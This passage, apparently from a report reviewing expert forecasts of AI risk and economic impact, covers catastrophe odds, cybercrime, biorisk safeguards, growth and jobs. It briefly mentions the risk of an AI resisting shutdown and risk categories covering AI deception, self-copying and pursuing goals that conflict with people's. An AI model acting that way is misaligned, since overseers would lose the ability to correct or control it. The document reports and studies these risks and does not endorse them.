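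Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to such numbers. Their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, existential risk probabilities do not come from a validated model or method. The objection is also relevant to LEAP's forecasts, since no AI catastrophe on the scale they cover has ever happened either. The ratio between two forecasts by the same person may be somewhat more reliable than either forecast, because someone whose answers are all three times too high would still get the ratio right. But that helps only if people estimate both figures. If a panelist writes down 1% and then multiplies it by five because fast progress feels much worse, we learn very little from the ratio.

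Optimists and pessimists on the panel mostly agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to require protective measures.

### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. In the rapid world, the median expert put that chance at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The institute then calculated what share of each panelist's total risk estimate came from AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one.

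Dividing 10% by 15% also gives 67%, but the two calculations need not agree. Here are three invented forecasters whose medians match the panel's.

| | AI-related catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Forecaster C | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The median AI forecast comes from B and the median total from C, so dividing one by the other mixes two people's beliefs. The median share is 50%, which comes from A's forecasts alone.

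With that caution, we can roughly estimate the risk from causes other than AI. In the rapid world it is about 5% (15% minus 10%). In the slow world, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7% and other causes account for 4.7%. Experts therefore seem to expect fast AI progress to add a new danger without much changing the old ones. This is a little surprising, because better medicine ought to make natural pandemics less deadly.

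The shares may differ partly because panelists classified disasters differently. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a low share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If a government started a nuclear war after an AI system misread a radar signal, some panelists might blame AI and others the weapons. They could agree on the chance of such a war and still report very different shares.

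### Accidents and attacks on a smaller scale

Most of the experts think a much smaller disaster is likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Most such events would probably qualify through deaths rather than damage, since one plane crash can kill more than 50 people but few disasters of any kind cost $100 billion.

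If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Panelists most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or assist a cyberattack. The next most common answer was military systems, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

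The 62% figure assumes no particular scenario, so it doesn't measure how much harm fast progress would add. It is more useful because people can check it. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger risks. They would probably learn most about larger disasters of the same kind. For example, they could learn a lot about infrastructure from a software fault that cut off a city's water, but little about whether an AI could resist attempts to shut it down.

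### Cybercrime losses by 2031

Cybercrime is easier to forecast than catastrophe because the FBI publishes the losses that victims report to it, which were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
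| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Many panelists expected deception to drive the losses, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims, and messages tailored to each victim. Those who forecast the highest losses thought AI favours attackers because old computer systems and human habits are hard to change. Deception on that scale would depend on expertise being easy to copy.

Most experts expect losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI advances rapidly, perhaps because they distrust a trend based on so few years. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, while the forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $85 billion in 2031. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if AI progress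 is rapid.

Faster AI progress could hardly account for the 24% gap in forecast losses for 2026, because nearly half the year had passed when the panel answered and the scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. Panelists may have reasoned that if AI was heading for rapid progress, it must already be more dangerous than they had thought, or they may have just raised every figure. Either would also inflate the gap for 2031, so faster progress probably doesn't account for all of the 52%.

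### Democracies that turn authoritarian

The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number to still be about two in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Four would mean that two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) had become authoritarian.

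The forecast without a scenario is a central estimate, which could stay at two even if experts saw a considerable chance of four. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the risk rises from zero to 25%, and it leaves the size of AI's contribution unclear.

Panelists who gave higher numbers argued that fast progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly by adding less democratic ones. Their concern is closer to Amodei's fear of governments abusing AI than to the slow loss of economic leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That loss would probably take longer than the ten years between the rapid scenario and 2040.

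### What capable AI would do to the risk of an epidemic

LEAP's scenarios change almost everything about AI at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) used much narrower conditions. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then forecast the risk again for each of 13 abilities that large language models might have, such as scoring highly on a particular test. Most of the experts (59%) had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

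The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts. The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI's abilities.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
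| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in force | 0.4% |

These are annual risks. If the risk stayed at 1.5% for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with about 3% at the baseline rate. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, like LEAP's for 2050, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm LEAP's result. LEAP compares two whole scenarios for the world, while the epidemic study supposes only a new test score in today's world. LEAP's catastrophe would also kill thousands of times as many people.

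Oddly, a test score raised participants' estimates of the risk slightly more than the ability to make a virus did. The difference is small and may be noise, but participants may have assumed that a model that passed the test could do many other things as well.

Forecasters expected safeguards to lower the median risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about 90% of the increase caused by AI. Under these safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and make it hard for users to trick the models into ignoring their restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell custom genetic material to check their customers and orders. Some of the measures would have to come early to work, because anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer has published it, and passing a law later would not remove those copies.

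### When the condition came true

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists some time after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the institute and the research organisation SecureBio tested it in April 2025. The experts had estimated that the annual risk would be about 1.5% once AI reached that level.

Later forecasters put the risk lower. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, and AI companies had strengthened some safeguards. But the result suggests that when a condition is met, people may not raise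 their forecasts as they said they would.

Parry and colleagues studied forecasts of a randomized trial that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The trial's 153 participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Of those who could use only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models, a difference of about one person. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

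When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems reasonable, because a trial with so few successes could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and it used models from the summer of 2025.

The forecasters also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed (25% instead of 5%), their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study for a world where half of non-experts could make a virus. Both groups evidently thought practical skill matters but other obstacles would still prevent most attacks.

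Experts have very little evidence to check such beliefs against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that forecasters of cyberattacks can consult decades of records, while there have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks. Forecasters therefore have to estimate biological risk by reasoning about attacks that never took place. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

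### A pilot study of faster AI research

Forecasters disagreed even more in a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute around the time of GPT-5's release in 2025. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted whether AI progress would become three times as fast and what that would do to society.

METR defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

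Bengio and colleagues cite these forecasts, which had a median of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Participants then forecast again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%, so most of the difference between the groups disappeared.

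The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Doubling would suggest explosive growth and halving a collapse, so not all of the events are simply harms. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

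Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed that progress was three or ten times as fast. A gap remained because the superforecasters had started so low. For example, if both groups tripled their answers, the superforecasters' 0.5% would become 1.5% and the other group's 18% would become 54%, so they would still disagree about whether the danger was large.

The written reasons partly explain this. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that even AGI would have such effects, because of technical and physical barriers and human intervention. Their position resembles the argument that bottlenecks would limit growth, but it also covers disasters.

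The medians come from 18 participants and could change a good deal if a few were replaced, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Its experts were also not a representative sample of AI researchers. But *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports the same division in an earlier project with 22 participants. The worried experts in that project put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

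### More capable AI or less time to prepare

LEAP's figures allow a rough test of how much of the extra risk comes from capability. If slow progress only postponed the same dangers, the slow world would follow the rapid world's path some years later. The slow forecast for 2050 is 1%, which the rapid forecast reaches in 2030, so the lag would be 20 years.

If the slow world stayed 20 years behind the rapid one, its risk by 2100 would equal the rapid world's risk by 2080, which is about 8% if the risk rises steadily between 2050 and 2100. The median expert forecasts 2% for the slow world. At the same steady rate, the rapid world would reach 2% in about 2035, so the slow world would have to be 65 years behind by 2100 to match that forecast.

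Panelists may expect people to use the extra decades to make AI safer, as their written reasons suggest. This seems more likely than slow progress alone to explain the result. A panelist who learns that AI was still only an assistant in 2030 may conclude that AGI is very hard to build. But a lag of 65 years would delay the rapid scenario's abilities until about 2095, whereas the median expert gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it comes this century, with no scenario assumed. The calculation can't show which explanation is right, because it treats medians of round numbers as one person's careful forecasts.

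The epidemic study gives more direct evidence about one danger, because it kept AI's abilities the same and changed only the safeguards. Its experts expected the safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk, so they evidently thought the risk depends more on how people respond to a capability than on the capability itself. This may not hold for loss of control, where nobody has an equally clear list of measures that would work.

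Extra time also helps only if governments and companies use it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations panel of 40 experts, said in July 2026 that AI was already outpacing governments' ability to adapt (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or limit the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

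Panelists who expected an early restriction on release thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that AI already had dangerous abilities. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would replace law, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because both models were already out.

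Scenarios with fast and slow AI progress may differ in other ways too. Fierce competition between companies could both speed up AI and weaken their safety work. If so, slowing the technology without easing the competition would remove only part of the risk. A survey could better isolate the benefit of extra time by asking forecasters to estimate the risk in the twenty years after AGI arrives, first if it arrives in 2030 and then if the same system arrives in 2060.

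## Growth, work and wealth: forecasts by economists and others

Governments have measured economic growth, employment and wealth for decades, so forecasters have far more data on them than on catastrophes. Karger and colleagues asked five groups how these would change in the United States by 2030 and by 2050. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took eight hours on average.

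Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 26 of those did not meet the criteria for their group. They invited every winner of the Nobel prize in economics, along with other prominent economists, but only two of the 69 economists who took part came from that list. The participating economists were also younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and continent changed the main results little.

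Participants forecast each quantity both overall and under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The industry and policy groups, which Karger and colleagues mostly combine as "AI experts", gave the rapid scenario 16%.

### Faster growth, less equally shared

The table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2050. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The growth rates are five-year averages, and the incomes are adjusted for inflation.

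| | Latest figure | Slow progress | Overall forecast | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

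Economists expect rapid AI progress to bring more growth and higher incomes than slow progress, but also fewer people working and more concentrated wealth.

The economists' forecast of 2.5% overall growth is fairly optimistic, even though it looks like no change. Karger and colleagues found two other projections for the late 2040s, of 1.3% and 1.6%. For 2025–2029, eight of the nine government and private forecasts they collected were also lower than the economists'. An ageing population would normally slow growth, so the economists may expect AI to offset much of that slowdown.

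With growth of 3.5%, the economy would double in 20 years instead of 28. By 2050 it would be about 25% larger than in the overall forecast. That is a big difference, but American growth averaged slightly more, 4.06%, from 1951 to 1973. (The paper's abstract gives "around 4%" for rapid progress because it combines the economists with the AI experts.)

The economists' written reasons help explain why they expect so little from AI that can outdo people at most tasks. They most often mentioned slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Others cited trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. A few thought rapid progress could hurt growth by causing unrest or worse. Karger and colleagues concede that participants may have stayed too close to past figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

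Workers can earn more even if they receive a smaller share of output. If the economy is 25% larger and workers receive 45% of output instead of 50%, their total income is about 13% higher. Because the labour force would be smaller, each person in it would earn about 19% more on average. Yet the median economist expects the middle household's income to be only 7% higher. Economists may expect the best-paid workers to receive most of the gain, or they may not have checked that their forecasts are consistent.

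### How a fall in participation becomes ten million jobs

Participation falls by seven percentage points in the rapid scenario, from 62% to 55%. Some of that would happen anyway as people retire. Karger and colleagues estimate how much from the slow scenario, in which participation falls by 2.8 points, to 59.2%. They attribute the remaining 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall, to AI. That is about 11 million people, out of a relevant US population of about 270 million. They round this down to 10 million, and the 60% to "roughly half", because the method is imprecise.

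The true difference could be larger. The population will probably grow by 2050, and AI may put some people out of work even in the slow scenario. The calculation also leaves out unemployment, since people looking for work still count as part of the labour force. Economists expect an unemployment rate of 6% with rapid progress and 5% with slow progress, which would add about another million people without jobs.

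Some of the 10 million "lost jobs" may be jobs that people choose to leave. In a richer country, more people might retire at 55 or stay at home with their children. The participation rate doesn't distinguish them from people who gave up looking for work, although the two groups would view AI very differently.

The AI experts expect more unemployment than the economists do, forecasting 8% in 2050 if progress is rapid. That is still below the 10–20% Amodei has said AI could cause within five years.

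Economists also forecast how rapid AI progress would change the mix of jobs by 2050. They expect care and service workers to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force, and blue-collar workers to shrink from 13% to 8%. They expect the white-collar share to stay at about 20%, even though AI in this scenario can do most office work better than people. Superforecasters expect it to fall to 16%. The economists may be assuming that firms will keep people in these jobs to direct and check AI.

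Karger and colleagues also found no relationship between economists' forecasts for individual occupations and a measure of how many of each occupation's tasks language models could speed up. Economists therefore don't seem to assume that the jobs most exposed to today's AI will disappear first.

### Differences between groups and within them

The next table compares the groups' median forecasts for 2050.

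| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Participation, rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Richest tenth's wealth, overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Richest tenth's wealth, rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

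The groups agree on the direction of nearly every change. They differ most over growth in the rapid scenario, where AI experts expect about 50% more than economists do. Unlike the other groups, superforecasters expect rapid progress to make almost no difference to how concentrated wealth is.

Forecasters within a group often disagree more than the groups do with each other. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of the economists gave central forecasts for growth between 3% and 4.5%, while the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 3.1% to 10%. At least a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more. Superforecasters were similarly divided about labor force participation. Their median forecast was 54.6%, but a quarter expected about 36% or less, which would mean that most adults were neither working nor looking for work.

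Individual economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 1% or less and a one-in-ten chance that it would be 7% or more. The economists' forecasts, as combined by Karger and colleagues, implied roughly a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation would be below 45%. At today's population, that would mean at least 46 million fewer people in the labour force than now. A government that planned only for the median forecast would be badly unprepared for such a drop.

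### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Published estimates differ even more than the survey's. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected 14 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in a model by the research group Epoch AI. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham as saying that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people's work.

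The published estimates seem to support him. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect less than 5% of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh's model gives growth of 18% a year, but only because it assumes machines will take over all tasks within 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the gap with which jobs AI can automate.

Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their own participants by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. In their formula, *Y* is the outcome, such as growth. *R* records whether AI progress is rapid (they combine the slow and moderate scenarios), and *I* is a forecaster chosen at random. E means an average, V means a variance, and the vertical bar means "given":

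V[*Y*] = E[V[*Y* | *R*, *I*]] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

An invented example shows what the four terms measure. Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2.4% overall and another expects 4%. For simplicity, each is certain how fast the economy would grow with rapid AI progress and without it. If they disagree only about AI, both might expect 6% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, but the first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the second gives it 50%. If they disagree only about economics, both might give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but the first expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the second expects 7%.

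The rows below follow the order of the terms in the formula. The last column gives the actual shares for economists' forecasts of growth in 2050.

| Source of variance | Pair who disagree about AI | Pair who disagree about economics | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0 | 0 | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 1.6 | 19.4% |
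| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 2.72 | 2.16 | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.64 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Total | 3.36 | 3.76 | 100% |

For the pair who disagree about AI, the overall forecasts of 2.4% and 4% are each 0.8 points from their average, so the variance is 0.8², or 0.64. For the other pair, the forecasts of 3% and 7% are each two points from their average, so the variance is 4. That variance applies only in the rapid scenario, so the formula multiplies it by the 40% chance of rapid progress to get 1.6.

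Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 19.4% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3%. The pattern is similar for participation and wealth. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

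Economists probably do disagree more about the effects of rapid AI progress than about its likelihood, but the ratio of 60 greatly exaggerates the difference. In the example, both pairs disagree equally about overall growth, yet the formula gives 1.6 for disagreement about economics and only 0.64 for disagreement about AI. This imbalance grows as rapid progress becomes less likely, and is about sevenfold at the 14% chance economists give it. In addition, nearly two thirds of the 19.4% comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists may be disagreeing about trade or retirement instead of AI. Correcting for both problems lowers the ratio to roughly 3.

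Some of the remaining disagreement may still be about AI. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists can agree on the rapid scenario and still expect very different AI in 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have read the same description and pictured different abilities. They think this mattered little, because those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

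Cunningham could also be right about the estimates he collected, because they rest on very different assumptions about AI. Most of the economists in the survey, by contrast, thought slow or moderate progress much more likely than rapid progress. Since they roughly agreed about the technology, they could disagree only about its effects.

### Why forecasters expect poorer countries to gain less

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panel about growth in other countries. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow by nearly 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. The experts also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

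LEAP's 5% is well above the 3.5% that Karger and colleagues' economists expect for the United States, mostly because different people answered. When LEAP's panel forecast US growth in February 2026 using the same scenarios, its economists forecast 4% for 2050 with rapid progress, and its experts as a whole forecast 5%. Economists made up 23% of the experts who answered that survey, compared with 57% of those in Karger and colleagues' sample.

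Poorer economies would still grow faster than rich ones, but their lead would shrink from about 2.4 percentage points to one. At the recent rates, a typical poorer economy doubles in size relative to a rich one in about 30 years. At the forecast rates, this would take more than 70. (These figures are for whole economies. Populations are growing faster in many poorer countries, so income per person would catch up more slowly still.)

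Some panelists thought AI would block the usual way for poor countries to grow richer. Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by moving people from farms into factories that made goods for export, and low wages helped them compete. If robots could make the same goods cheaply in rich countries, companies would have less reason to build factories in poorer ones. Karger and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who expect AI to strengthen a few dominant firms and concentrate their profits in the richest countries.

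Poorer countries are also less ready to use AI. The World Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (2026) points to weaker digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills. A month earlier, the World Bank (2026) warned that countries without the necessary physical and institutional foundations might fall behind. Productivity gains also depend on the kind of work people do. According to Cunningham, economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to raise productivity more than four times as much in Luxembourg as in Romania, because richer European countries have more office work, such as finance, that AI can assist.

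These disadvantages could change in opposite directions as AI improves. Having few office workers would matter less as AI moved beyond office work, and cheap AI doctors or teachers might help most where human ones are scarcest. But low wages would become less of an advantage as robots got better. The panel forecasts a smaller gain in 2050, which suggests that it expects the disadvantages to outweigh such benefits.

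### What explosive growth would require

None of the groups' median forecasts comes close to "explosive growth", which economists often take to mean about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent world rate. An economy growing at 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.4 times as large at 3.5%.

Some economic models do allow such growth. A country that keeps buying machines normally runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less than the one before. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. In a simple model, the growth rate is then

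*g* = *s* × *A* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest in new machines, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose *A* is 0.5 and *d* is 5%. If people invest a fifth of output, the economy grows by 5% a year, and if they invest half, it grows by 20%.

Growth in this model is fast but steady. It accelerates if the machines also do research and keep finding ways to get more output from each dollar of equipment, because *A* then rises. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which finds that automating both production and research could make growth accelerate continually.

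For this to happen, AI and robots would have to do practically all essential work, or bottlenecks would remain. Supplies of energy, chips and raw materials would have to grow about as fast as the economy. People would have to invest an unusually large part of what they produced rather than spend it on themselves. Governments would have to allow all this, and AI researchers would have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

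Epoch AI's model gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its standard assumptions, but the conditions for such growth are demanding. In the model, world investment in computing may rise about fiftyfold, to more than a tenth of all economic output. The model also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's long-run benefit, while real companies need to find lenders and earn a profit. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he does not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

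Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu nevertheless put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can replace human labour broadly. LEAP's experts see only a 10% chance that advanced economies will grow by 10% or more in 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. The different dates and conditions explain part of this gap. LEAP's rapid scenario requires AI to surpass people at most tasks, but not all. It also allows AI to cost as much as the people it replaces, in which case firms would save little by switching.

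But AI would have another 20 years to become cheaper and more capable after 2030. Economists who forecast 3.5% for 2050 must expect either the obstacles to last for decades or AI progress to slow. The models cannot show which forecast is right, because their results depend on their assumptions. The AI experts who forecast 10% or more expect at least some of the obstacles to disappear by 2050.

### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

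Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies, four of which would directly help people who lose work or income:

- **Retraining:** up to $25,000 a year for two years for workers in industries at high risk of automation, paid for by a small payroll tax.
- **Unemployment insurance:** 75% of a displaced worker's former salary for up to 18 months, paid for by higher payroll taxes on employers.
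- **Basic income:** $1,000 a month for every adult, paid for by a 15% tax on all goods and services.
- **Job guarantee:** a federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one, paid for by a 0.5% sales tax of the same kind.

(The other two were a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI and a large federal programme to speed up AI research.)

| Support for the policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
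|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

All four groups favour the targeted measures, but the public also tends to support broader ones. Members of the public are about four times as likely as economists to want a job guarantee, although they are, if anything, slightly less worried about people leaving the labour force. The public and economists therefore seem to disagree more about government policy than about AI's effects.

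Economists considered more than employment when choosing which policies to support. Most did not support the job guarantee, although they expected it to raise labour force participation more than any of the other policies. A majority favoured unemployment insurance, some because it would make society more stable, even though they expected it to have no effect on growth or participation.

Respondents were almost evenly split on basic income, with 38.2% against it. The main objections were that it would discourage work and that a 15% tax was a high price to pay for it. Respondents expected the policy to lower labor force participation by about two percentage points. Because the question combined the payment with the tax, the results don't show how many would support a basic income funded in another way, such as a tax on AI companies' profits.

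Karger and colleagues asked about support without specifying a scenario, so these answers mostly concern a future in which AI progress is slow or moderate. Opinions might be quite different in the rapid scenario. Retraining helps a displaced accountant only if there is other work to retrain for, and several economists doubted that retraining programmes could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did. Some participants thought a basic income would then become inevitable.

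## Which risks experts put first, and what they expect for governments and social life

The Forecasting Research Institute chose which dangers its panels would forecast, so the forecasts can't show which dangers experts would address first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, covers a much wider range of risks. Its researchers, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked the experts which AI risks were most severe, who was most exposed to them and who should address them.

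### Twenty-four risks and the people who rated them

The researchers took their list from MIT's AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. These range from familiar risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, to more speculative ones, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's goals.

The categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or a mismatch between the AI's aims and its operators'. The researchers concede that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong in both.

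To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers emailed 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. More than two thirds of those who named an employer worked for universities or other research organisations, and only nine people worked for frontier AI companies. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

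Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. This kept people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects. However, people who specialise in a danger probably take it more seriously than most, which would push all the ratings up.

### The highest-ranked risks

For each risk, experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for both "business as usual", in which nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

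| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to deploy AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
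| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means very little. Which column a reader uses matters more. AI that acts against people's goals did not make the top five, even though its chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, about 17%, was higher than that of false information. Two hypothetical risks show how this can happen.

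| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.5 |
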